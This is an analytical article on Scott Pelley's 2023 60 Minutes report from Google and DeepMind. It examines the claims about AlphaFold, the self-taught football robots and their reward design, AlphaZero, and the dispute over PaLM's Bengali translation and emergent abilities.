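# Scott Pelley's 2023 60 Minutes report from Google DeepMind

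## The broadcast and Hassabis's account of DeepMind's aims

On 16 April 2023, *60 Minutes*, the weekly newsmagazine of the American network CBS, ran a double-length report on artificial intelligence (AI) at Google. The correspondent was Scott Pelley, whom the network fired in June 2026 (CBS News, 2026). Pelley filmed part of the report in London at DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and interviewed its chief executive and co-founder, Demis Hassabis. The report's three recurring themes are that machines now teach themselves skills, that the people who build them do not fully understand them, and that society may be unready for the technology's risks.

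A neural network is a program made of many adjustable numerical connections. Training sets their values automatically, changing them slightly again and again until the outputs improve. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned the reward. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained this on air by asking Pelley to complete the phrase "peanut butter and". Bard, the chatbot Google had just released, ran on a language model. Hassabis set DeepMind the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the range of human cognitive abilities.

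### The programme and its setting

The segment's title was "The Revolution". According to CBS's *Public Affairs Broadcasts* (2023), the network's own log for that month, the programme ran from 7:03 to 8:03 pm and also included an interview with the author David Grann. Denise Schrier Cetta produced both parts of the AI report, the second with Katie Brennan. CBS lists six interviewees: Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive; Manyika; Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president; Vincent Vanhoucke, a director of robotics; and, from DeepMind, Hassabis and Raia Hadsell, its vice president of research and robotics. All six worked for Google or DeepMind. Pelley mentions critics of the technology only in his narration and does not name them. CBS News' trailer, *Revolution*, advertised his access to the two sites. Reporters given such access usually see what the host is ready to show them.

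In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the first and longer stretch of the report takes place in Mountain View, California, where Hsiao and Manyika demonstrated Google's chatbot, Bard. Bard summarised the New Testament in 17 words, continued a six-word short story with invented characters and a plot about a miscarriage, and recommended five books on inflation, none of which exists. Pelley then moved to London for Hadsell's football-playing robots and the interview with Hassabis, and went back to California for Vanhoucke's robots, one of which fetched an apple. Pichai's remarks about systems that nobody fully understands also belong to the Google part in California. DeepMind's part of the programme covered games, robots and proteins. The log's description of the whole report as a conversation with Google executives at the DeepMind lab is therefore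 wrong for most of it.

Google was then under commercial pressure from Microsoft, which had linked its search engine to a chatbot in February. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 26 days before the broadcast. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) called it an early experiment. *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023), an Associated Press report, described it more bluntly as a product built to counter Microsoft's early lead.

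On 20 April, four days after the broadcast, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team inside Google Research, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. Alba and Love (2023) reported the merger for Bloomberg as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. The Next Web added that the two groups had become rivals within the company. DeepMind, which had about 1,000 people by Pelley's count, was therefore in its last week as a separate company when the report aired. The merger may explain why CBS's log places Vanhoucke at DeepMind, although Pelley met him among Google's engineers in California.

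*CBS, '60 Minutes' again get most weekly television viewership* (Herbert, 2023) gives the programme's Nielsen average as 7.376 million viewers, the only one in prime time that week above 7 million. The figure covers the whole hour, including the Grann segment, and counts only people who watched live or later the same day. Adweek (2023) put the programme's average for the 2022–23 season at 8.87 million, but that figure comes from a different Nielsen measure, so the difference does not show that the AI report drew a small audience. CBS repeated the AI report on 9 July 2023, according to the network's log for that quarter in the public file of NewsChannel5 (2023), a Nashville station.

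### From the founding to the sale

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, ranked second in the world for his age at 12, and at 17 he co-created the video game *Theme Park*. He studied computer science at Cambridge, earned a PhD in cognitive neuroscience for research on memory and imagination, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

At that time, he told Pelley, "nobody was doing AI". He said that nothing was happening in industry, investors rolled their eyes, and the founders could barely raise money. He put this more carefully four days later, in the message to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published with news of the merger. There he said that in 2010 many people thought *general* AI was farfetched science fiction, decades away. This narrower claim is easier to believe. Investors probably found DeepMind's goal odder than the fact that it worked on AI at all.

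Hassabis said he had always believed AI would be the most important invention humanity will ever make. He offered no argument for this on air, so the case for it has to rest on the two programs he showed: AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He was also confident that people would adapt to the pace of change.

Pelley said in his narration that one reason for DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google was Google's computing power, and he gave the example of a data centre in Pryor, Oklahoma, one of 23. The motive makes sense because training these systems means adjusting a network's connections over and over. AlphaZero, by Hassabis's account, played itself tens of millions of times, and a small company would have struggled to pay for much training of that kind.

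Pelley then attributed the rise of AI to two advances, the availability of human knowledge online and sheer computing power, which he said "very loosely approximates" the brain's networks and abilities. This conflates the processors with the neural network that runs on them. The limited resemblance to a brain lies in the design of the network, whose adjustable connections are roughly analogous to those between nerve cells. The processors make it practical to train a large network.

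Hassabis said that memory, imagination, planning and reinforcement learning are all things "known about how the brain does it", and that DeepMind wanted to replicate some of them. The word "known" somewhat overstates the science. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between two of Pelley's interviewees, he says that we do not fully understand how scientific creativity works even in human experts. But the more modest claim that DeepMind borrowed some ideas from neuroscience and tried to build them fits his training and doesn't require a complete theory of the brain.

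### AlphaFold and the billion years

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Drug researchers want to know this shape because it largely determines what the protein does. Finding it by experiment is slow and requires expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. Checking every possible shape is not feasible, since Hassabis estimates that an average protein could take about 10^300 of them.

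Pelley told viewers that DeepMind created a program for the problem and "set it loose", which leaves out most of the work. Hassabis said immediately afterward that figuring out how to build the system took four or five years, and that it was probably the most complex project DeepMind had undertaken. Pelley's description also omits the work of structural biologists, who, as Hassabis and Manyika explain, had determined about 150,000 structures over the previous thirty to forty years. This was "just about enough data" for the program to learn from. AlphaFold learned which patterns of amino acids go with which shapes, so it needs to consider only a tiny fraction of the possibilities for a new protein. Because it learned from solved examples rather than by trial and error, Pelley's line that elements such as reinforcement learning led to AlphaFold is doubtful, at least about reinforcement learning.

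The result is fast. The program produces a plausible structure in seconds, and in about a year DeepMind ran it on all the roughly 200 million proteins known to science. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it put the predictions in a free public database. Pelley asked how long the traditional methods would have taken. Hassabis answered with a sum:

200 million proteins × 5 years of PhD work each = 1 billion years of PhD work

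The multiplication is right. Hassabis said the figure of five years per protein was a rule of thumb he had heard from biologist friends. CBS News' companion article, *The AI revolution*, omits that qualification and gives five years as the time an average scientist needs for one protein.

At five years each, the 150,000 structures that biologists had already found would have taken 750,000 years of work. Spread over thirty to forty years, that is 19,000 to 25,000 people working on nothing else. That number is large but not impossible, so the five-year rule could still hold, but the estimate depends heavily on it. Some proteins are far harder than others, methods improve, and a structure is easier to find when someone has already solved a close relative. If the true average were one year, the billion years would become 200 million.

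A bigger problem is that the sum counts every prediction as an experimental result. AlphaFold's confidence scores for its predictions vary between proteins and between parts of the same protein. Hassabis now describes the output as correct to an approximation "at least good enough for practical purposes". He also calls the predictions of AlphaFold 2, the version behind the database, static snapshots, whereas real proteins move and change shape as they interact. A fairer sum would include a third term, the share of predictions good enough to replace an experiment. The figure given on air implied that this share was 100%. If it were half, and the average experiment took one year, the saving would be 100 million years.

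That is still absurdly large, and it fairly shows that laboratories were never going to map 200 million proteins one at a time. But no one would have commissioned most of that work, so it is odd to call the billion years a saving. The value of the database depends on how many of its entries people need, and on how often a prediction spares them an experiment or leads them to a better one.

Asked how researchers had used AlphaFold, Hassabis mentioned malaria vaccines, enzymes that eat plastic waste, and new antibiotics. This research was still in progress, and he did not name a finished product. A team that starts from a predicted structure still has to make the vaccine and test it. AlphaFold 3, the successor, models how proteins interact in pairs with each other and with other molecules such as DNA. Hassabis hopes eventually to simulate a cell, so that researchers could explore ideas by computer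 and use the laboratory only to validate the results.

AlphaFold is still a considerable achievement. Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, which is much better evidence of its scientific worth than the billion-year figure. How far it supports his larger claim about AI is a separate question. In the 2026 conversation he says a problem suits today's methods if it has an enormous space of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator) to learn the layout of that space, and a clear measure of success. Protein structure, chess and Go all meet these conditions, and he thinks many other scientific problems do too. If he is right, programs like AlphaFold could matter a great deal to science without being general.

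### AGI and self-awareness

Pelley said in his narration that most AI systems do one or two things well, and that the football robots cannot write a grocery list. He described the ultimate goal as AGI, "a learning machine that can score on a wide range of talents". Hassabis does not use the term in any answer that CBS aired. AGI was certainly his goal, since he named it in the message to staff four days later, but the definition on air was much looser than his. Bard could already produce essays, stories, verse and Latin in April 2023, and a viewer could reasonably have considered that a wide range of talents. In the 2026 conversation, Hassabis says he has always defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. One test he proposes there is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in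 1915.

Hassabis also discussed whether such a machine would be conscious of itself. He said that philosophers have not settled on a definition of consciousness. If the word means something like self-awareness, he said, AI could possibly have it one day, but he "definitely" did not think that any system had it at the time.

Hassabis's caution about the future is reasonable. His "definitely" is harder to account for, because he gave no test that the systems of 2023 had failed. He also replaced the question of whether machines have feelings with the question of whether they are self-aware. A machine might keep track of its own state and abilities, which is a kind of self-awareness, without it feeling like anything to be that machine, and most people who worry about the matter have the feeling in mind.

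Manyika had been firmer in California. When asked why it helps people, Bard had replied that doing so made it happy, and Manyika told Pelley that there was "nobody there". He said the program had learned from books full of human feeling, so its output was bound to look like feeling at times. This is a good reason to give Bard's reply no weight as evidence, but it does not show that nobody is there, because a system could have learned to write that sentence whether or not it had experiences.

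## What the self-taught machines learned and what engineers supplied

The football match is the first thing viewers see of DeepMind. Small humanoid robots chase a ball around an indoor pitch, one of them scores, and Raia Hadsell points out the different ways of walking and blocking that the program developed. Pelley says that humans did not program the robots to play and that they learned the game by themselves. He also says, in the CBS News transcript, that engineers used motion capture (recording a moving body with cameras and markers) to teach the program to move like a human. But on the pitch, he says, the robots "were told only that the object was to score", and the program spent about two weeks testing moves, dropping those that failed and building on those that worked. 60 Minutes left out the motion capture in its own post that day, which the football site The18 (2023) reproduced,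 and wrote that the robots "were told one thing: score".

CBS later repeated the claim when it reused the football footage in Pelley's interview with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. But DeepMind had tried training simulated players on goals alone, and they never learned to stand up.

### Two skills, then one player

The robots almost certainly came from the project that Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) described in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Hadsell co-wrote the paper. The preprint appeared in the same month as the broadcast, and *Science Robotics* published a revised version in 2024. The robot is a cheap commercial model, 51 cm tall, with 20 motorised joints. It plays one-against-one on a pitch five metres by four.

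All the learning took place in a computer simulation, in two stages. In the first, the researchers trained two skills separately. For getting up, they took three key poses from an existing scripted routine and rewarded the program for matching those poses and others in between. For scoring, they put the program up against an untrained opponent, which fell almost at once and stayed down. They also ended the episode whenever the learner fell.

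In the second stage the engineers merged the two skills into one player. At first they penalised the player for acting differently from the relevant skill, which was scoring when it was upright and getting up when it was not. The penalty faded to zero once the player's expected rewards passed a set threshold, so the player could surpass both skills. Its opponents were mostly earlier versions of itself, an arrangement called self-play, so they started as beginners and got harder to beat as the player improved. Haarnoja and colleagues found that self-play produced slightly better players than training against a fixed set of six opponents, even in matches against those same six.

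The researchers then copied the finished network onto the real robots with no further training. Because a simulation never quite matches a real machine, they had varied the simulation throughout training by changing the floor's friction, delaying the sensor readings, adding weight to the torso and shoving the robot every one to three seconds. Without these disturbances, the real robots fell every step or two and could not score.

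Pelley's line that "with practice, they get better" is therefore true only of the program, because the robots on the pitch got worse with use, mainly because their hip joints worked loose or their joint sensors drifted. He did explain that the program plays thousands of games independently of the robots, but that number is far too low. The second stage alone took 262 days of simulated time, and since no match lasts more than 50 seconds, that is at least 450,000 matches.

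Many copies of the player trained in parallel, so 912 days of simulated experience took 240 hours of real time. Getting up took 14 hours, scoring 158 and the full game 68. The total is ten days, so "about two weeks" is a fair description.

### The engineers' contribution

The poses for getting up were only part of what people supplied. The researchers limited how far each joint could turn, to stop the limbs from hitting each other. They fitted bumpers and new forearms. Fourteen cameras around the pitch tracked markers on the robots and the ball and sent the positions to the players, so in the main experiments the robots did not have to see anything. (In an early trial with a version that used only the robot's own camera and body sensors, it scored from all ten simulated penalty kicks and six of ten real ones.)

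The rewards took the most judgement. Besides the reward for goals, Haarnoja and colleagues used reward shaping, which means adding small rewards for helpful intermediate behaviour. The simulation runs in steps, 40 to the second, and for the full game the program collected the following:

| Event or behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | +1,000 |
| Conceding a goal | −1,000 |
| Moving forward | +0.1 per step for each metre per second |
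| Moving towards the ball | +0.05 per step for each metre per second |
| Standing upright | up to +0.02 per step |
| Lying on the ground, leaving the pitch or entering the goal area | −0.5 per step |
| Heading into a nearby opponent | up to −1 per step |
| Straining the knees | −0.01 per step for each unit of torque |

The researchers added the knee penalty because early players walked and kicked so hard that they broke their gears. The reward for standing upright discouraged a forward lean that made walking faster in simulation but toppled the real robot. The researchers chose the weights through an extensive search. Scoring was the aim and by far the largest single reward, but it was not the only thing the robots "were told".

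### What happened with goals alone

Haarnoja and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part was doing. They removed both the separately trained skills and the shaped rewards, so the program was rewarded or penalized only when someone scored. This is very close to the situation Pelley described. The players did learn to score, by rolling across the floor to the ball and knocking it into the goal with a leg.

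Rolling satisfies the instruction "score", which does not mention walking. It also keeps a player from learning a better method, because a player that begins to stand will fall many times and score less while it learns. The researchers met the same problem when training the scoring skill, so they ended the episode at every fall.

Haarnoja and colleagues then put the shaped rewards back but still left out the trained skills. The players got up and stood still, never walking or scoring, although there were rewards for moving forward and towards the ball. The researchers conclude that learning to get up and learning to play at the same time was too hard a search. A more specific reason may be the size of the rewards and penalties. A player on the ground loses 0.5 points at every step, whereas a good walker gains less than 0.1 points per step from its speed, so a beginner that is likely to fall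 does better by standing still.

The walking reward looks trivial beside 1,000 points for a goal, and one might wonder why it was needed. The answer lies in the discount, a setting that makes later rewards count for less. Here it was 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its present value for every step of delay. Haarnoja and colleagues do not work the following sum, but it follows from their settings. The trained robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, which earns about 0.057 per step for forward speed. If it keeps walking indefinitely, the present value is

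0.057 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.057 ÷ 0.01 = 5.7

A goal *n* steps away has a present value of 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5.7 when *n* is about 514, or roughly 13 seconds at 40 steps a second. A goal further off than this is worth less now than steady walking, and a goal at the end of a 50-second match is worth about two millionths of a point.

This hardly matters for a player that can already walk. In 13 seconds it covers more than seven metres, which is longer than the pitch, so a goal is nearly always close enough to be worth pursuing. A beginner's next goal may be minutes away or may never come, and the reward for moving forward gives it something to improve in the meantime. When the researchers removed only that reward, the scoring skill did not develop. Removing the reward for moving towards the ball slowed the skill's development at first, but the final result was slightly better.

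### What the program found for itself

The learning was still real. Nobody wrote instructions for the walk, the kick or the defending. The poses covered getting up, and the rewards favoured speed without specifying a gait. The program learned a walk that used the arms for balance and touched the ground mostly with the edges of the feet, and a quick turn that pivoted on one foot. It took shorter steps when defending. It also learned to place itself between the ball and its own goal when the opponent was about to shoot, although it had no specific reward for blocking. Hadsell's remark about different ways to walk and to block was accurate.

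In the 2024 version of the paper, the learned player walked 181% faster than the scripted controller (156% in the preprint), turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up. But the scripted controller is deliberately cautious, and each comparison rests on ten trials. In the turning test, the learned player fell in three of 13 attempts, and the researchers discarded the falls and ran those attempts again. The scripted controller stayed up in all ten of its attempts. In football, turning four times as fast may well be worth the extra falls.

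Another test started the robot face down, with the ball in the centre of the pitch and a motionless opponent, and gave it ten seconds to get up and score. It succeeded 70% of the time in simulation and 58% in reality, a respectable transfer for a robot that had never touched a real ball. Still, the players Pelley's narration called "all-stars" failed this undefended test about two times in five.

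### Where the passing came from

Hadsell also showed Pelley a clip in which a red player stops the ball, passes it back and then goes for the goal. She said that the players all run after the ball at first, like six-year-olds, and later learn to divide the work. Her description cannot apply to the robots' one-against-one game, in which players have no teammates. Haarnoja and colleagues ran preliminary two-a-side experiments, but they report only that a player held back when its teammate was nearer the ball.

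Her description fits another DeepMind project much better. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained teams of two simulated humanoid players. The match is an inference, since no study is named in the CBS transcript, but the details agree closely. For about the first 24 hours of training, both teammates crowded around the ball. After that they began to separate, and one would often run upfield as if expecting a pass. About two weeks into the six-week training, the best player decisively beat each of 13 test opponents. Pelley's "about two weeks" could therefore have come from either project.

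The motion capture also fits the project by Liu and colleagues, who began with an hour and three-quarters of recordings of people playing scripted football scenes and trained the figures to imitate the movements. The figures then learned four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. After that they played full matches, with shaped rewards for moving to the ball and for moving it towards the goal. The robot project used motion capture to show the players where everything was, not to teach them to move. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes a third candidate for the scene on air, separate work in which the same model of robot learned to walk and dribble from recordings of people. Pelley's account seems to combine at least two projects, which would explain how his robots could learn human movement from engineers and yet be told only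 to score.

Passing is still the best example of something the machines learned without being shown. Recordings and drills taught the figures to move and kick, but none of the shaped rewards was for passing or staying apart from a teammate. By the end of training, more than 85% of the time only one of the two teammates was close to the ball, and 6% of touches were passes of five metres or more. Liu and colleagues also set up situations where passing should help, with one player deep in its own half and its teammate on a wing. The first player kicked towards the teammate's side about 60% of the time, up from less than half early in training. Random kicking would give about 50%, so the players did coordinate, but much more loosely than they appear to in one neat clip.

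### AlphaZero and the meaning of "creative"

"Self-taught" describes AlphaZero much better. Hassabis told Pelley that the program starts the morning playing chess at random, can beat him and most other players by lunchtime, and is stronger than the world champion by evening. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports, if anything, faster progress. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program already far beyond any human, after four hours. The full training took nine hours and 44 million games, which agrees with the "tens of millions" Hassabis mentioned on air.

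The training took only a day because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and 64 more to train the network. One of the 5,000, working alone, would have needed about five years to generate the games.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses both to decide which continuations to explore, and in training it simulates 800 of them for each move. After each game, training brings the network's estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The only reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

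Engineers supplied the search procedure, a network design suited to a grid, and perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search uses to work out what each move leads to. They supplied no human games or advice about good play. AlphaZero could manage without shaped rewards partly because even badly played chess games end. A robot that moves its joints at random mostly falls over, but two chess players moving at random will finish a game or reach the length limit and draw, and some of those games have a winner to learn from.

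AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in its first published match against Stockfish. Both programs had a fixed minute for every move, which is not how people or programs normally play. A later match used three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report 155 wins and six losses in 1,000 games, leaving 839 draws. Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%, but it was still clearly the stronger program.

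Pelley said that AlphaZero "dreamed up a winning chess strategy no human had ever seen", and asked how a mere machine could be creative. Hassabis gave a sensible and more modest answer, that so much self-play lets it explore parts of chess that people had not thought about. Much of what AlphaZero found was already familiar. Silver and colleagues note that it rediscovered common human openings and the importance of keeping the king safe. Experts were struck by its willingness to give up pieces early for an advantage that came only much later. Sacrifice is an old idea in chess, so the novelty was more in where AlphaZero used it and how well it worked. The former world champion Garry Kasparov was pleased to find the style "much like my own".

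AlphaZero was creative if creativity means finding moves that are new and good. It did not choose the game or define winning, but grandmasters don't either, and people still consider them creative. Later research on AlphaZero's internal concepts examined the separate question of whether anything inside the program resembles a human player's ideas.

### Beyond the pitch

Hadsell told Pelley that the football research could eventually lead to robots that leave the factory for mining, dangerous construction work or disaster recovery. Her robots were not ready for such work, since they ran for only five to ten minutes on a charge, needed regular repairs and relied on cameras fixed around a small rubber floor. Haarnoja and colleagues did not test their method on a larger machine, which a fall would damage more.

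Larger humanoid robots have since played football too. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025, teams played without remote control, though the robots often fell over and ran into one another.

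## What it meant to say that developers do not fully understand their systems

Nobody programmed the football players' walk or AlphaZero's sacrifices. Pelley's report also contained two stronger claims: that AI systems acquire abilities their makers did not expect, and that nobody can fully explain how the systems work inside. Any of these three claims can be true without the others.

Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded simulated players only for goals, and the players learned to roll to the ball. Nobody programmed the rolling, and it may well have been a surprise, but the reward explains it. AlphaZero's success at chess, by contrast, was no great mystery, because DeepMind built it to win. But its judgement of any single position depends on a huge number of adjusted connections, and an engineer cannot simply read the reasons from them.

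### From the black box to the football pitch

In the CBS News transcript, Pelley calls "emergent properties" the most mysterious issue he discussed. He says some systems are teaching themselves skills "they weren't expected to have", and that how this happens is not well understood. His example is a Google program that translated Bengali. After a short comment from Manyika, Pichai says people in the field call an aspect of "this" a black box, because "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong".

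The transcript has no question before Pichai's answer, so it is hard to know what he meant by the first "this". He describes the difficulty of explaining particular replies, including wrong ones, which applies to everything a language model writes, whether or not the ability behind it surprised anyone. The answer sounds like a comment on the Bengali story because it comes straight after it. Pichai also said Google had "some ideas" and that its understanding was improving.

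Pelley objected that Google did not fully understand the system and had still "turned it loose on society". Pichai replied that he didn't think we fully understand the human mind either. Pelley then wondered whether Bard's short story had come from "that black box". Pichai described one view that the programs only repeat material from the internet and another that they are beginning to reason and plan. He recommended humility.

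Hassabis took no part in this exchange, though he told Pelley in 2025 that new abilities emerge in training. Almost immediately after the exchange, the report moves to London to see "what's coming next in machine learning". Pelley's main point about the robots there is that humans did not program them to play football, and Hadsell soon describes coordination "emerging in the play". DeepMind's researchers knew what they had rewarded, and they could remove a reward and see what changed. They did not know how the finished network turned its inputs into a particular kick. This gap was much narrower than the one viewers had just heard about in Google's understanding of its chatbot, though viewers could easily take the two to be the same.

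### The dispute over Bengali

According to the narration, the Google program "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". 60 Minutes made the same claim on Twitter, as Fox News reported. CBS did not name the program on air, but a spokesperson told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, the language model whose technology Google later built into Bard. Manyika said that with very little prompting the program could now "translate all of Bengali".

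Prompting gives a finished model some text to continue, without changing the model's connections. A few examples in a prompt can show the model which task the user wants, but they cannot supply the vocabulary and grammar of a language, so PaLM must have learned most of its Bengali before it was prompted.

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, made this point on Twitter within days. She noted that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali in the training data. A model trained on Bengali, she wrote, will "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali" when someone prompts it in Bengali.

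Press reports disagree about how much Bengali there was. BuzzFeed News and TweakTown give 0.026% of the training data, and Fox News gives 0.006%. The Daily Beast instead reports a count from the paper's datasheet of roughly 194 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. PaLM's training text came to 780 billion tokens, 5% of them computer code:

194 million ÷ 780 billion = 0.025%

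194 million ÷ 741 billion (without the code) = 0.026%

The Fox figure is therefore probably a slip. Bengali made up a tiny share of PaLM's training data, but even at four tokens per word, that share came to nearly 50 million words, the length of several hundred novels.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, also objected to Manyika's sentence. She told BuzzFeed News that "all of Bengali" was an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim", and asked on Twitter how anyone had tested it.

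Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had trained the model on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions, and that PaLM had learned those abilities on its own. This account is much more careful than CBS's narration. It is also more careful than Pichai's claim, when he demonstrated PaLM at Google's 2022 developer conference, that the model had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel sentences are a sentence and its translation, the usual training material for translation software.

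### The translations in PaLM's training data

A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported a search of PaLM's training data for such sentences. Cherry and Foster worked at Google. The researchers divided the text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and used a language tagger to find those that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. A second program converted each sentence into a list of numbers, designed so that sentences with the same meaning get similar numbers in any language. The researchers then paired the sentences whose numbers were closest and filtered out implausible pairs.

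They found more than 30 million translation pairs. Of these, 43,046 were between Bengali and English, spread over 16,138 passages, compared with 6.6 million pairs for French. Some web pages and books print a text in two languages, and Google had collected these along with everything else.

The Bengali count is an estimate. The researchers checked a sample by hand only for French, and they warn that their tools may do worse on other languages. They did show that the French pairs were usable by training a separate translation program on them, which scored within a point of one trained on the same amount of standard translation data. Some of the Bengali pairs may be spurious, but Pichai's "never" would be true only if all 43,046 were spurious.

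Briakou and colleagues also provide a partial answer to Bender's question about testing. They gave PaLM 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia to translate into English and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. With five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 35.4 from Bengali and 47.2 from French. PaLM had a real ability to translate Bengali, and Manyika was right that it took very little prompting, but the test covered only about a thousand sentences of encyclopedia prose, far less than "all of Bengali".

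Translation into Bengali supports Mitchell's account of prompting. When the researchers asked for Bengali without giving examples, 66.5% of PaLM's output was in the right language. Writing the language's name in Bengali instead of English raised that share to 99.5%. Changing one label cannot have taught PaLM any Bengali, so it must have made clearer what the user wanted.

It is harder to establish how much of PaLM's translation ability came from translations in its training data. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations. The scores below are averages for translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

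| Size of model | All the data | Without translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion connections | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 8 billion connections | 24.0 | 22.2 |

The smaller model depended heavily on the translations and the larger one much less. The researchers did not repeat the experiment at PaLM's size of 540 billion connections. If the trend continued, PaLM might have translated tolerably without any parallel sentences. That is a guess, and it is less certain for Bengali than for French because the 8-billion-connection model could hardly translate the less common languages even with all the data.

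CBS's wording is false, because Google trained PaLM on Bengali. Pichai's 2022 claim about parallel sentences is almost certainly false too, although he may have believed it. Post's statement is true if "trained to translate" means that somebody set translation as a goal, since Google trained PaLM only to predict the next token. It is misleading if it suggests that PaLM learned to translate without seeing any translations. When a page gives a Bengali sentence followed by its English translation, predicting the English is practice in translation, whatever the engineers intended. An accurate script would have said that Google trained the program on some Bengali, including a few translations, and found that it could translate fairly well when shown examples.

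CBS does not appear to have corrected the claim. The network's listing for the July repeat, *7/9/2023* (2023), advertised "the human-like side of AI at Google". A May 2024 copy of the online transcript still contains the Bengali sentence. According to the editor's note there, CBS edited the text to match the video, but the error is in the video too. The clip went viral again in February 2026. NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI* (2026) attributed Manyika's claim to Pichai, but noted that the model had already been trained on a large multilingual dataset.

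### Whether the ability was unexpected

By April 2023, nobody at Google should have been surprised that a language model could translate. Briakou and colleagues cite 2020 research on GPT-3, an earlier model from OpenAI, showing that such models could translate without being deliberately trained to do so. Google had also demonstrated PaLM's Bengali on stage in 2022.

The word "emergent" has several meanings here. The best-known definition, from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues quoted in *Emergence* (2025), is that an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates this use, which is about sudden jumps in performance as models grow, from a looser one, in which an emergent ability is anything a model can do without explicit training for it. Post was using the looser sense. Pelley's "weren't expected to have" has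 a third meaning, which depends on what the engineers expected, and they can expect a model to pick up skills that nobody deliberately taught it.

PaLM's translation roughly fits the 2022 definition. For the 29 least common languages that Briakou and colleagues studied, including Bengali, the average score for translation into English with five examples was 0.8 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.4 for PaLM. PaLM also trained on far more text, so size alone may not account for the difference.

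Some of these jumps may come from the way researchers keep score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, which Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023. Suppose a task counts as solved only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right is *p*¹⁰:

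| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model that improves steadily on single tokens will seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly acquire the skill. The translation metric BLEU gives credit for partial matches, but it also rewards runs of consecutive correct words, so part of the sudden improvement in Bengali could have the same cause.

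This is a good argument against the idea that something abrupt happens inside the network. It is weaker evidence that engineers can foresee what a larger model will do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, accepts that smoother measures can make the leaps disappear, but still treats such abilities as hard to predict from smaller models. A user who needs a whole answer to be right will also still see a sudden improvement. And even a perfectly predictable ability can be one that nobody can explain, so the argument does not resolve the "black box" problem Pichai described.

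### Mystery and responsibility

Bender thought that calling these systems mysterious was harmful as well as wrong. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* describes a blog post in which she called Pichai's comparison with the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand". Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it did not understand, and the comparison did not answer him because companies do not release human minds. She argued that people who make this comparison are trying either to avoid accountability or to sell the system as "some mysterious, magical, autonomous being". She also told BuzzFeed News that believing these systems have mysterious properties makes it harder to write suitable regulation.

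She was right that the comparison did not answer Pelley's question. Pichai gave a better answer elsewhere in the report, saying that Google had released Bard in a limited way and was holding back more advanced versions for testing. That may not have been enough, but it was at least a reason, and in giving it Pichai accepted that the decision was Google's.

Bender's most useful remark, quoted by Bjarnason (2023) in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, is that creating "ignorance about the training data" is bound to make a system's performance surprising. Mitchell went further and suggested that Google's executives had an incentive not to look. Neither critic was neutral, since Google had dismissed Mitchell after a dispute that began with a paper Bender co-wrote. But the Bengali figures were Google's own, and anyone could check them. Much of the Bengali mystery came from ignorance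 about the training data, and Briakou and colleagues cleared up a good part of it by searching that data, without explaining any of the connections in the network.

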